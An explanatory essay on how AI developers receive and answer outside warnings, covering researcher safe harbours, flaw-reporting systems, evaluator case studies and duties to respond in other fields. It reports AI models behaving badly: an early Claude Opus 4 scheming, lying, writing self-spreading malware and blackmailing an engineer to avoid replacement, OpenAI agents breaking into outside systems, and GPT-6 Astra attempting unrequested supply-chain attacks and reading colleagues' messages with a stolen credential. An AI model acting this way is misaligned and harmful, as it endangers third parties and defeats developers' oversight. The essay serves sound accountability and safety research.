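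The first report must state what the developer has done or intends to do in response. Like the Model Report, this statement goes to officials, not to whoever raised the problem. Samwald and colleagues tried to make developers less reluctant to report by stating in the Code that reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing.

### Protecting uninvited researchers

A company's automated systems have difficulty distinguishing a researcher who tries to make a chatbot produce bomb-making instructions from somebody who wants to make a bomb. In 2024 Longpre and his co-authors found that the leading companies' terms of service prohibited independent research into most of the sensitive flaws, and that some companies had suspended researchers' accounts without warning, explanation or a chance to appeal. They warned that researchers might therefore choose milder subjects, such as flaws in text instead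 of more shocking ones in images. Much of this evidence comes from their own experience and that of people they know, so it shows that the problem exists but not how common it is.

Longpre and colleagues proposed two protections for researchers who act in good faith and follow a developer's rules for disclosing flaws. The developer would promise not to sue them (a legal safe harbour) and would not suspend their accounts for the research (a technical safe harbour). More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in support.

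A criminal can claim to be a researcher. To address this, the proposal would let trusted universities or nonprofits vouch for people, or give anyone whose account the company suspends a transparent way to appeal. With vouching, the company no longer picks its own critics, which matters because researchers had the impression that knowing someone at OpenAI helped them get into its access programmes. But vouching does little for a talented hobbyist with no institution, who would have to rely on the appeal.

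The Code of Practice has since put a narrower version into effect for its signatories, which include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Under Measure 3.5, a signatory gives an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable released version of its model, the model's written reasoning if available, and the version with the fewest safeguards. The developer publishes its criteria for assessing applications, so evaluators can apply without being invited. Models "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model are exempt from this measure too.

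The developer also promises not to retaliate against these evaluators, legally or technically, for testing the model or publishing what they find. In return, the evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse people's data, endanger the public or use their findings to make threats. They must also follow the developer's disclosure procedure, which can't delay publication for more than 30 business days after the developer learns of the findings. The developer can exceed this limit only in exceptional cases, for example if publication would materially increase a systemic risk.

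The promise covers "the independent external evaluators", which seems to mean those who applied and were accepted. A doctor who finds a dangerous flaw while using her ordinary account would still depend on the company's goodwill. *FLARE-AI*, a June 2026 paper that shares several authors with the original proposal, still called safe harbours "essential" and researchers' liability a difficult question. Reporting anonymously would give the doctor some protection without any promise from the developer, but of the four developer forms in that survey (one from Anthropic, one from Google and two from OpenAI), only Anthropic's allowed it.

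### Sending one report to many developers

The same trick often works on several companies' models, so a researcher who finds one may have to report it to each company. Many of the researchers in the *FLARE-AI* survey didn't know which reporting channels existed. The forms also varied in length, from 7 fields on one of OpenAI's to 53 on the one used by MITRE, a nonprofit that catalogues attacks on AI systems. The survey found little evidence that developers pass reports on to competitors whose models could have the same flaw, so a researcher who tells only one company may leave the others exposed.

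In 2025, Longpre and others proposed a process for disclosing AI flaws, and the open-source reporting system FLARE-AI builds on that work. A reporter first indicates whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the system directs the reporter to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence can be a crime. Otherwise, it asks further questions, only six of which are compulsory, and produces a report in a standard format that computers can read. The reporter can keep the report private or send it to any of dozens of developers, security agencies and databases. FLARE-AI doesn't store a copy, so it isn't an obvious target for thieves looking for unfixed flaws.

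OpenAI, Anthropic and Google contributed to the design of FLARE-AI, and several of the participating organisations have agreed to connect their systems to it. Longpre and colleagues have tried prototypes with security researchers but haven't yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster fixes. FLARE-AI addresses the stages at which a report gets lost on the way to a developer, but it can't make anyone at the developer read the report. It may also give developers more reports to read, because it makes it easy to send each one to ten companies.

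Bommasani and colleagues propose that the government also collect reports of harm, as it does for drug side effects. Reporting would be mandatory for developers and voluntary for users. They suggest starting with a short list of clearly defined harms, because broader schemes in other fields have collected so many uninformative reports that the useful ones were hard to find. They also warn that companies may under-report harms even when the law requires them to report.

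### Two intrusions and who knew about them

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents got into the systems of Hugging Face and Services Australia, the agency that runs Australia's Medicare health insurance. Neither organisation had any part in testing the agents. Both lacked some of the facts they needed, and OpenAI was slow to supply them.

| What happened | Hugging Face | Medicare statistics portal |
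|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents got in | 11 to 13 July | 18 June (19 June in Australia) |
| The affected organisation first knew | Within days | 11 September |
| OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible | About 18 to 20 July | By 12 August |
| OpenAI contacted the organisation | About 20 July | 10 September |
| The public learned of the intrusion | 16 July | Late September |
| The public learned of OpenAI's role | 21 July | Late September |

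Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an autonomous AI agent system had carried out the intrusion from start to finish. Hugging Face didn't yet know whose system it was. According to *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, by Satter, Seetharaman and Cai, two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI realised it was responsible only after that post. OpenAI's staff found clues in the company's logs over the following weekend. Reuters couldn't establish what had prompted them to look. OpenAI said the reporting contained "several inaccuracies" but didn't identify them.

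Of the two companies, only Hugging Face could see the damage, and only OpenAI had the records that explained it. A reporting form on OpenAI's website would not have helped, because Hugging Face had no particular reason to contact OpenAI. Hugging Face needed a way to ask all developers to search their logs. Publishing the disclosure did that, whether or not it prompted OpenAI's search.

Services Australia did not know that the Medicare portal had been breached until OpenAI told it. OpenAI found the intrusion while reviewing past tests and had recorded it by 12 August, 54 days after it happened. It took another 29 days to tell anyone in Australia, a delay it attributed to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. OpenAI sent its warning to an email address where members of the public can report security problems.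 Staff at Services Australia saw the email a day and a half later, confirmed the problem on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office was told on 19 September, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents released in November.

OpenAI said it had found no evidence that its model had reached patients' records, and Services Australia rated the impact as low. The delay is still troubling. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary inquiry that Australia might never have discovered the intrusion without the email. OpenAI has now told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. A duty to weigh outside evidence doesn't help an organisation that doesn't know it was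 affected, so the developer must first have a duty to notify it promptly.

The Code's deadlines wouldn't have filled this gap. Even if the intrusion had counted as a serious breach, the Code would have required OpenAI to tell regulators within five days, but not to tell Services Australia.

Prompt notice also benefits the developer. Once Services Australia knew about the intrusion, its security team checked its own logs for anything the agent had done beyond what OpenAI described. Nobody else could make that check, and logs may not be kept indefinitely. Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI had learned to "inform, even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). The company promised to notify affected parties immediately, send them regular updates, and monitor new models more closely during training. It also said it would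 support compulsory reporting of breaches, which the Australian government is considering.

The documents show that on 18 September, Services Australia's security chief texted that he would seek a promise from OpenAI not to publish anything about the intrusion without mutual agreement. An agency may have good reasons to want that while it is still fixing the vulnerability. But Australians who rely on Medicare had an interest in hearing about the intrusion, so the agency didn't necessarily speak for everyone affected on this point.

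### A channel or a say

Nearly everyone in this debate accepts that affected people should be able to report harm, but they disagree about whether that is enough. On the narrower view, the public is a source of information, and the developer uses people's reports of what went wrong to improve the model. The Code mostly takes this view, since it lists community consultations among the ways a developer might gather information about a risk.

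In *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object that organisers let people criticise finished systems but not shape those still in development. Drawing on 26 interviews and visits to three public red-teaming events, they ask whether the public is "a resource being used". A parent at such an event could show that a chatbot gives bad advice after an hour of conversation, but couldn't argue that the company shouldn't offer it to 13-year-olds.

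Whether a channel is enough seems to depend on the question. A pharmacist doesn't need a vote to report how many letters lack a dose, because that is a matter of fact. But suppose that ending every conversation with the crisis-line charity's chatbot after 45 minutes would better protect some teenagers and deprive some lonely adults of the only company they have at night. Reports can't settle how to weigh one effect against the other, and the developer isn't an obvious choice to decide alone, because it earns money from long conversations.

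Consultations with affected people tend to attract those with strong feelings or free time, and people harmed by a fault may want a restriction that would harm others. Choosing a panel at random, as for a jury, would avoid some of these problems, though the developer would still brief the panel and could slant the briefing. The panel could not meet for every update, so it would suit lasting choices, such as a minimum age, better than urgent ones. Requiring the developer to respond publicly to the panel's recommendations would give its members influence without a veto.

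Dai and colleagues propose something in between. They believe that people who deal with an AI system should be able to express their view of it "in a nontrivial way", and they propose reporting schemes in which whoever runs the scheme adds up the reports and acts if they show a certain pattern. For example, a developer could announce in advance that it would withdraw an update whenever complaints about medical advice rose fivefold in a week. Users would then collectively have some power over the decision, although none of them would have a vote. However, the developer could set the trigger too high, or organised groups could set it off with false complaints. Having a hospital or a nonprofit run the scheme would help with the first problem but probably not the second.

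A tenant whom a screening tool has confused with someone else can't join a panel or fill in a form about a model she has never heard of. The AI Act gives people a right to complain to a national authority about infringements, as Bommasani and colleagues note, but she can't use it until someone tells her that a model scored her. The landlord is best placed to do that.

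## What developers have done with outside warnings

A tenant may never learn which company's model scored her, but professional testers do reach developers, and there are public accounts of what followed from a few of their warnings. These cases are the best available test of the claim that developers already listen, which, if true, would mean that a legal duty would add little.

A developer that takes an outside warning seriously might correct a document, improve a test, repair the model, or change who can use the model and how. Correcting a document costs very little, but changing the terms of release can cost weeks of sales, so developers are least likely to do it just for show.

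### Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4

Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, it hired Apollo Research to test an early version for sabotage and deception. Apollo found more strategic deception than in any other leading model it had studied. In some tests the model tried to write self-spreading malware, forged legal documents, or left hidden notes for future copies of itself, all to undermine its developers' intentions. When testers asked follow-up questions, it sometimes kept lying. Apollo thought these attempts would probably have failed in practice and that the model wasn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, but it still advised Anthropic not to deploy that version "either internally or externally".

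Anthropic printed this advice in its *System Card* (2025) for the model, and Fortune (2025) reported it two days after the release. Anthropic accepted most of the finding and said its own staff had seen much the same behaviour. It attributed the problem largely to the early version's tendency to obey harmful standing instructions, which mattered because most of Apollo's tests told the model to pursue some goal "at any cost". Anthropic had also accidentally left a relevant dataset out of training. It restored the data, made several other changes and concluded that it had largely fixed the fault. It pointed out that Apollo's scenarios were artificial, with toy company names such as "SocialMedia Co.", but conceded that the increase in bad behaviour from its previous model was "highly concerning".

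Anthropic released a different version of the model from the one Apollo had warned about, so it didn't exactly override Apollo. But it had no results from Apollo's tests for the final model. It relied mainly on its own automated audits to conclude that the model now behaved roughly like others already on the market.

That conclusion may well be right, but some of Anthropic's other results are a reason to want a second opinion. In one scenario, the final model was given emails showing that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair. It tried to blackmail him in 84% of runs, even when the emails implied that its replacement shared its values. Anthropic designed the scenario to leave the model no option except blackmail or accepting replacement, and it described such extreme behaviour as rare, though more common than in earlier models.

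Apollo had already written its tests, so repeating them on the final version should have taken less work than the original assessment. A bad result would have shown before launch that the repair had failed, though a good one would have been only moderately reassuring because the model might have learned to recognise the scenarios. Apollo had also advised against using the early version inside Anthropic, and the company didn't say in its reply whether staff stopped using it.

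Anthropic did make the terms of release stricter, but for a different reason. It launched Opus 4 under "AI Safety Level 3", a tougher set of safeguards and security measures, because it couldn't rule out that the model would help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The safeguards blocked every harmful answer when Anthropic repeated its biology questions with them on.

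Outside evidence contributed to this decision. Several red-teaming partners told Anthropic that Opus 4 performed "qualitatively differently" from any model they had tested, and Anthropic consulted outside experts on the final results. Outsiders cannot tell how much the red-teamers' reports counted, because Anthropic also had its own tests and trials, and its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer made the decision. Still, this is good evidence that outside findings can contribute to tighter deployment conditions, at least when they agree with the developer's own.

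### Half of the recommendations on gpt-oss

OpenAI kept a fuller account of what it did with outside advice on gpt-oss, the downloadable model it released on 5 August 2025. METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang commented on the company's retraining experiment. They read an early draft of the research paper and non-public details of the training data, and had an hour to question the people who designed the method.

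According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the reviewers made 22 recommendations and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers had marked as urgent. Its changes included adding training data on faulty laboratory procedures, counting refusals separately from real failures, and replacing an out-of-date virology test. OpenAI also built a new test from procedures that biologists had used but never put online, so that the model couldn't have seen the answers. The retrained model scored below the threshold OpenAI had set from experts' results on that test, which supported OpenAI's conclusion that gpt-oss did not reach the company's "High" danger level for biology.

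OpenAI also gave reasons for declining the other three urgent recommendations:

| Recommendation | OpenAI's reason for declining it |
|---|---|
| In every test, let the model make several attempts and keep the best | It had partly tried this elsewhere and expected little gain from repeating everything |
| Drop ProtocolQA, a test of finding errors in laboratory procedures, from the criteria for "High" | The test gave a safety signal that no other test gave, and wider changes to the criteria were out of scope |
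| Measure how far an open model could fill in the answers that closed models refuse to give | Closed models answered nearly all of the harmless stand-in questions, so the result would reveal little about malicious ones |

These reasons are specific enough to dispute, and the one about ProtocolQA should be questioned. METR (2025) noted that o3, an earlier OpenAI model, had beaten the expert level on three of four biology tests, all except ProtocolQA. If a model has to beat the experts on every test to count as "High", keeping ProtocolQA makes it easier for a model to stay below that threshold. The new test did support the same conclusion, which is somewhat reassuring.

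Outsiders can't tell whether ProtocolQA was decisive, because OpenAI hasn't published the rule it used to decide. METR had asked for clear criteria as one of its urgent recommendations. OpenAI replied that it uses "a holistic process". When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but it didn't share them or the reasoning behind them.

The adoption rate also depends on what OpenAI let the reviewers recommend. A suggestion was in scope if it would help draw out dangerous abilities or add a test, was relevant to catastrophic risk, and would take no more than 14 business days to carry out. METR didn't assess whether OpenAI should release the model. It proposed one low-priority safeguard, which it lists as not implemented. The reviewers' published recommendations don't include a delay, so the case doesn't show how OpenAI would have responded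 to a request for one.

SecureBio also tested the retrained model and found that it generally did better on biological tasks than DeepSeek R1-0528, the strongest downloadable competitor at the time. This counted against releasing gpt-oss, although the comparison was uneven because nobody had retrained the DeepSeek model. OpenAI responded by comparing gpt-oss with Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, two downloadable models released during the review, and found them competitive with it. SecureBio's finding may therefore have been accurate at the time but out of date by the launch.

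METR published its own account on 23 October, 11 weeks after people began downloading the model. OpenAI had the right to approve the text and asked METR to remove a reference to differences between the draft and the published paper. METR agreed and says its conclusions stayed the same. METR counts 8 of its 17 recommendations as implemented, while OpenAI claimed 9.

### METR's questions about sabotage

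Later in 2025, a question from outside the company led Anthropic to correct a belief about its own training. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) argued that there was a very low but not negligible risk of Anthropic's models sabotaging people's work in ways that contribute to a catastrophe. METR started reviewing a draft on 20 August, three months after Opus 4 launched, and the report and the review came out together on 28 October.

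According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR sent Anthropic a list of assumptions that Anthropic's argument seemed to need. One was that training hadn't penalised the model for writing down bad intentions in its reasoning. A model penalised this way might learn to hide its intentions instead of giving them up, which would make its written reasoning a poor guide to its aims. Anthropic first answered that there had been a negligible amount of this pressure. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked into it, found that the amount might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

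This counts against the argument that outsiders have little to teach a developer about its own model. METR couldn't have found the answer alone because it had no access to the training process, but Anthropic might not have looked again if METR hadn't asked. To check the company's answers, METR also asked to interview employees who hadn't seen them. It had completed only one interview by the time it published, and noticed no substantial inconsistencies.

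An earlier version of METR's review listed 6 significant problems and 17 minor ones. The final version lists 3 significant problems and 9 minor ones, some of them new. METR still thought that Opus 4 could in theory act on bad aims "instinctually", without reasoning about them in writing. It also thought that Anthropic was too confident that the model hadn't recognised its alignment tests, and that Anthropic hadn't explained how hard it would be to poison training data or sabotage safety research. None of this changed METR's view that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low. Anthropic checked the review for confidential material and published it unchanged.

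The review improved the report but had no effect on who could use the models. METR agreed with the main conclusion, so it had no reason to ask for restrictions. If it had disagreed, customers would already have been using Opus 4 for five months by the time it objected. Anthropic also let METR talk to Apollo about the early version of Opus 4, so METR's conclusion gives some retrospective support to Anthropic's judgement that the final version wouldn't cause a catastrophe, though it doesn't replace the missing retest.

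Anthropic has since repeated this process. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed two versions of a sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, and in May METR (2026) did much the same for a section of a Risk Report on the dangers of automating AI research. Both times, METR expected Anthropic to update the public text to match the revisions METR had seen. During METR's 2026 pilot inside the company, which Charnock and colleagues describe, Anthropic fixed a fault in its monitoring within a day.

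### Simulated attacks by GPT-6 Astra

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported on 28 September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Such attacks reach their victims by tampering with software they rely on. A pre-release version of Astra completed an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). Nobody had asked for the attacks, and the targets were outside the model's assignment. OpenAI's filters against hacking were off during the test.

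OpenAI had begun releasing Astra on 3 September, 25 days before AISI's post. In its launch system card, OpenAI described Astra as better aligned than Sol and stronger at "staying within its authorized scope". Its evidence included a simulation using tasks from its own programmers' work. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the security company Socket, gives the details. In 54,218 tasks, OpenAI recorded 34 of the more serious flags for Astra and 73 for Sol, or about 6 and 13 per 10,000 tasks. In one flagged case, Astra extracted a password-like credential and used it to read colleagues' Slack messages. It also searched for credentials more often than Sol did, despite having fewer flags overall.

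Both results can be true. Most programming tasks offer no opportunity to attack anybody, so a model could behave better on average but worse when an opportunity arises. Astra is also much better at hacking than Sol, so if both models tried an attack equally often but Sol usually failed, Astra would still complete more of them. Whether Astra attempts more attacks or just succeeds more often hardly matters to a company whose software is the target, but it matters a good deal to OpenAI, because safer training should reduce attempts, while a more skilled model needs tighter limits on what it can reach.

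OpenAI already had restrictions in place when AISI published. On 1 September, in its account of preparing Astra for release, OpenAI rated the model "Critical" for hacking and planned to give only a small group of testers the full hacking ability. Restricting access mainly addresses people who ask Astra to attack something. Monitoring what the model does is more relevant to attacks nobody has asked for, and OpenAI announced at the launch that it was deploying such monitoring broadly.

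Those statements came more than three weeks before AISI's post, so they aren't a reply to it. But AISI tested a pre-release version and OpenAI may have seen the result early, so the statements may still reflect what AISI had found. If OpenAI did know the result, customers choosing Astra for unsupervised work had good reason to want the figure on 3 September.

### Two decisions that rested on internal evidence

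OpenAI's treatment of its own testers is a useful comparison because the company can question them for as long as it likes and has no reason to suspect them of seeking publicity.

In April 2025, some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that an update to GPT-4o behaved slightly oddly. But the standard tests looked good, and users in a live trial seemed to like the update. None of the tests that decided the launch specifically measured flattery. OpenAI released the update despite the testers' concerns, which it couldn't quantify. It withdrew the update after public complaints and admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that releasing it had been the wrong decision. It promised that such concerns could block future launches even when the usage figures looked good.

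Seventeen months later, on 28 September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope.

OpenAI may have learned from GPT-4o, but other differences between the two cases could also explain why it acted differently. In 2026 it had results from failed tests, whereas in 2025 it had testers' impressions. The 2026 fault was also more dangerous, and it resembled the behaviour behind that summer's break-ins, including the one at Hugging Face, so another incident would have been very hard to excuse. Still, the decision shows that a developer will sometimes give up a planned launch when no outsider can force it to.

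The GPT-4o case is less encouraging for outside testers. OpenAI set aside the impressions of its own experts, so a charity that writes to say a chatbot "seems too eager to please" has little chance of being heeded. It would do better to send a count, such as 9 failures in 50 conversations. But flattery was hard to count before somebody built a test for it, and developers will often first learn of new kinds of fault from somebody's impression.

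### What the public record leaves out

Most private warnings are missing from the public record. A developer that ignores one has little reason to announce it, and a confidentiality agreement may prevent the tester from disclosing it. Developers may also delay a launch because of an outside finding without saying so, so some of the missing cases would reflect well on them. But a company that has acted responsibly usually wants credit for it, so ignored warnings are probably missing more often than heeded ones.

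Developers also choose what to publish, and sometimes have a say in what evaluators publish. This had improved a little by early 2026, when the companies in the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* had no right to approve METR's industry-wide report, although METR warned that the pilot was "not designed to provide robust accountability". The cases here also come from only two companies, both of which publish more than many of their competitors. People can criticise Anthropic over Apollo's advice largely because Anthropic published it. When Fortune covered that release, it noted that Google and OpenAI had recently drawn criticism for late or missing reports on their models. A developer that publishes nothing won't appear in a survey like this one, and readers can't tell from its absence whether it listens to outside warnings.

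Even the best-documented numbers are hard to check. METR sent OpenAI 17 recommendations on gpt-oss and marked 6 as urgent. OpenAI's totals for all three reviewers are 22 recommendations, 12 of them urgent. If those totals are right, the other two reviewers sent 5 recommendations and marked 6 as urgent, which is impossible. OpenAI may have split or merged some recommendations, but an outsider can't reconstruct how.

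It is harder still to show that a warning caused a change. Anthropic had already noticed the early version's faults, so it would probably have retrained Opus 4 even without Apollo's report. The reported reason for stopping GPT-6.1 Astra was OpenAI's internal tests, but the news appeared on the same day as AISI's post about similar behaviour in Astra, so the dates alone could suggest that AISI was responsible. METR's question about training pressure is much better evidence of influence, because METR describes each step from Anthropic's first answer to the revised text.

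With those limits, the cases suggest that developers do read outside findings and often improve a test, a document or a safeguard in response. No published account of these cases shows that an outside warning delayed a launch. In two of the cases where the developer answered in detail, outsiders could not check the answer because they lacked a repeat of Apollo's tests on the final Opus 4 in one case and OpenAI's criteria for a "High" rating in the other.

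| Who raised it, and what they found | Timing | What they asked for | What the developer did, and its reason | Did the terms of release change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo: an early Claude Opus 4 often schemed and deceived | Before release | Don't deploy that version | Retrained the model, blaming its obedience to harmful instructions, and didn't repeat Apollo's tests | Not for this reason |
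| Outside red-teamers: Opus 4 differed markedly from earlier models | Before release | No published request | Added safeguards because it couldn't rule out help with weapons | Yes, stricter safeguards |
| METR, SecureBio and Kang: weaknesses in OpenAI's gpt-oss experiment | Before release | 22 changes, mostly to the tests | Adopted 11 and explained why it declined three urgent ones | No |
| METR: gaps in Anthropic's sabotage report | After release | Better evidence and more tests | Revised the report after finding an error about training | No |
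| METR: a fault in Anthropic's internal monitoring | During internal use | A repair | Fixed it within a day | No release at issue |
| AISI: GPT-6 Astra made unrequested attacks in 29.2% of simulated runs | Tested before release, published 25 days after it began | No request in AISI's summary | Had already claimed better alignment and announced monitoring | Limits on hacking came before AISI's post |
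| OpenAI's own testers: the GPT-4o update felt slightly off | Before release | Voiced unease | Released it because tests and usage looked good | Only after public complaints |
| OpenAI's own tests: GPT-6.1 Astra strayed outside its authorised scope | Before the planned release | Not applicable | Shelved the October launch because of the test results | Yes, no October release |

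## What similar duties have achieved in other fields

The AI developers in the public record mostly decided for themselves how to respond to warnings. In other fields, the law has long required some organisations to consider, answer or follow outside advice, so there is evidence on what such duties achieve, but it is hard to interpret. A department that adopts 80% of an adviser's recommendations might have made the same changes without any duty, or the adviser might have learned to recommend only what the department would accept. Hardly any studies compare similar organisations with and without the duty.

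People also disagree about how much AI can borrow from other industries. Kierans and colleagues describe one group that would apply the controls from safety-critical industries to AI with little adjustment, and another that would add continuous monitoring after release. They favour a third group, which would pick a different tool for each kind of harm. A tailored approach seems sensible here too, since it matters a good deal whether the advice goes to a council, a hospital or a company with a product to sell.

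### Considering responses to a consultation

An English public body that has a duty to consult must follow four rules, which a barrister proposed in a 1985 case and the judge accepted. It must consult while its plans are still at a formative stage, give enough reasons for people to respond intelligently, and allow them adequate time. The responses must then be "conscientiously taken into account" in the final decision. The Court of Appeal later endorsed these rules, according to Legal Action Group's *R (Moseley) v Haringey LBC [2014] UKSC 56*.

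The press summary of the UK Supreme Court's *R (on the application of Moseley) v London Borough of Haringey* (2014) shows how a duty to consult works. In 2012 Haringey council in London faced a cut in government funding for council tax relief and proposed to pass it on to claimants. Its consultation document asked how to share out the loss, without mentioning that the council could instead raise the tax, cut services or use its reserves. Only about 20 of 1,287 responses mentioned other ways to find the money. The court unanimously declared the consultation unlawful but didn't order a new one, which it considered disproportionate, and Ms Moseley didn't get her relief back.

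She won because of what the council had told residents beforehand, which the judges could read. It would have been much harder to prove that officials had received good responses and ignored them, since the rules don't require officials to reply. There seems to be no reliable count of how often such consultations change decisions, so the evidence for this duty is mostly legal.

The rule that consultation must happen while a plan is still formative would transfer well to AI, because an evaluator who gets a model four days before launch is commenting on a plan that is no longer open. Enforcing the rule would require a new law, because courts review a council's decisions on the basis that it exercises public power, and they have no similar power over a private company's product launch.

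### Answering comments on American regulations

Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, American agencies must generally publish a proposed regulation, invite comments and consider them. They then issue the final version with a "concise general statement" of its basis and purpose. Although the Act does not expressly require replies, courts have interpreted it to require agencies to respond to significant comments, a duty the Supreme Court confirmed in *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015).

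In *Home Box Office v. FCC* (1977), a federal appeals court said that a significant comment must raise a point that, if true, would cast doubt on the agency's position and require a change to the proposal. The developer in the invented case of the Portuguese filter used nearly the same test to decide whether the laboratory's finding needed an answer. The test lets an agency with a million comments group the duplicates and skip the irrelevant ones.

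A court can refuse to enforce a regulation if the agency ignored a significant comment on it. In the 1970s the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tried to enforce a rule on heating and salting smoked fish to prevent botulism. Commenters had warned that the required treatment would ruin whitefish as a commercial product, and the agency never answered them. In *United States v. Nova Scotia Food Products* (1977), an appeals court refused to enforce the rule against a whitefish processor, partly for that reason. The court didn't say the commenters were right, and the FDA could have kept its rule by explaining why they were wrong.

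Comments seem to change regulations, but some commenters have more influence than others. *A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006) compared almost 1,700 comments on more than 30 regulations with the changes agencies made between the draft and the final text. Business commenters influenced the final rules, while other commenters had no measurable influence. Businesses may have sent better evidence, so this doesn't prove favouritism. But it suggests that even if AI developers had to answer all serious findings, a bank that builds on their models might have more influence on deployment conditions than a tenants' group.

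The duty to respond to outside evidence works largely because a judge can strike down a regulation, and undo years of the agency's work, if the agency responds poorly, but no one has that power over an AI release.

### Ninety days to answer accident investigators

The National Transportation Safety Board investigates American transport accidents but can't order anyone to change anything. Under section 1135 of title 49 of the U.S. Code, the Secretary of Transportation has 90 days to tell the Board in writing whether the department will adopt a recommendation completely, in part or not at all. The reply must include a timetable for any part the department accepts and detailed reasons for any part it refuses. The Board puts the recommendation and the reply in a free public database. The Secretary also reports to Congress every year on airline recommendations that the department has refused or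 not finished, and must explain any missed deadlines.

The Board keeps a recommendation open until it has judged the recipient's response, which usually takes several years. In September 2022 a missing lock ring let part of a seaplane's controls unscrew, and the plane crashed near Mutiny Bay in Washington State, killing all ten people aboard. The Board made three recommendations to the manufacturer, which rewrote its maintenance manual and warned operators about unapproved seals. In April 2026 the Board judged these changes adequate and closed all three recommendations, according to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendations*. Section 1135 requires only the Secretary to reply, so the manufacturer acted without that legal duty. Part of the system's success may therefore come from the Board's reputation and persistence.

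The available counts suggest that most recommendations eventually succeed:

| Who counted | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The Board, in an old figure | More than 12,100 recommendations since 1967 | Success rate of almost 82% |
| The Board, for 2025 | Recommendations closed that year, for all recipients | 67 acceptable, 9 unacceptable |
| Journalists | 1,396 aviation recommendations to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) since 2000 | Nearly 25% ended as unacceptable, or the Board replaced them after a later crash |

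The old figure comes from AVweb's *…And NTSB Struggles To Resolve Safety Issues*, and the journalists' count comes from InvestigateTV's *Up in the Air*. All three rely on the Board's own assessments, and none shows what would have happened without a duty to reply.

A prompt answer also doesn't guarantee prompt action. In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Reagan National Airport, outside Washington, killing 67 people. A year later the Board issued 50 recommendations, nearly three dozen of them to the FAA, part of the transport department. In May 2026 the FAA's head told senators that the agency was making progress, though AIN (2026) noted that the Board might not accept its approach to many of the recommendations. In July the Board's chair said in *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations* (Homendy, 2026) that "we are no closer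 today" to addressing many of the serious gaps.

The Board has legal powers to gather evidence, whereas most AI evaluators see only what the developer agrees to show them. It also usually investigates after people have died, when the danger is no longer in dispute. An AI evaluator who warns of an attack that hasn't happened has a harder case to make. A developer could also replace the model two or three times while a recommendation stayed open.

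### Coroners' reports on preventing deaths

A coroner in England and Wales who finds a continuing danger to life must report it to whoever could reduce it. The recipient has 56 days to describe what it has done or will do, with a timetable, or to explain why it proposes no action. Judge Alexia Durran, the Chief Coroner, stresses that coroners can only raise concerns and can't recommend particular remedies (Durran (2025), in *Report of the Chief Coroner to the Lord Chancellor*). After sending the report, a coroner can extend the deadline but can't chase a missing reply or reject a bad one.

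Estimates of how many recipients reply vary widely. Coroners issued 713 reports in 2024, and 16 still lacked at least one reply when Durran published her report in September 2025. Clyde & Co's *Prevention of Future Death reports* (2026) puts that at just over 2% and concludes that the system is broadly effective. But *Preventable deaths involving opioids in England and Wales, 2013–2022* found that fewer than half of the recipients had replied or had their replies published. In *Deaths from cardiovascular disease involving anticoagulants*, 60% of NHS trusts replied but only 19% of professional bodies did.

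Different methods probably explain much of the gap. Durran's office asked coroners whether they had received the missing letters, while researchers outside the system depend largely on published replies, and not all replies are published. The researchers' figures also cover earlier years, before Durran began naming organisations that hadn't replied.

She published the first list on 31 December 2024, and some of the overdue replies arrived afterwards. Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Non-responses to Prevention of Future Death (PFD) reports* (2026) shows 25 reports with missing replies for 2024, then 12, 9 and 3 for the next three six-month periods. The fall is encouraging but may overstate the policy's effect, because the 2024 list covers almost a whole year. That list may also be out of date, since it still has 25 entries although Durran counted 16. Seven of the 25 entries name the Ministry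 of Justice, the department responsible for coroner policy.

Getting a reply is also much easier than getting a good one. *Institutional Abuse, Neglect and Harm in UK Community Mental Health Services* summarises a 2023 study by Baker and others of 210 replies about deaths linked to mental health. Some replies were generic and didn't address the coroner's concern, some cited existing policies that wouldn't have prevented the death, and some blamed another organisation. *Does Regulation 28 Prevent Future Deaths?* (Mitu, Elsayed and colleagues, 2026), a review of eight studies, reports that similar concerns recur year after year and that the preventive effect is unclear, partly because nobody tracks the outcomes.

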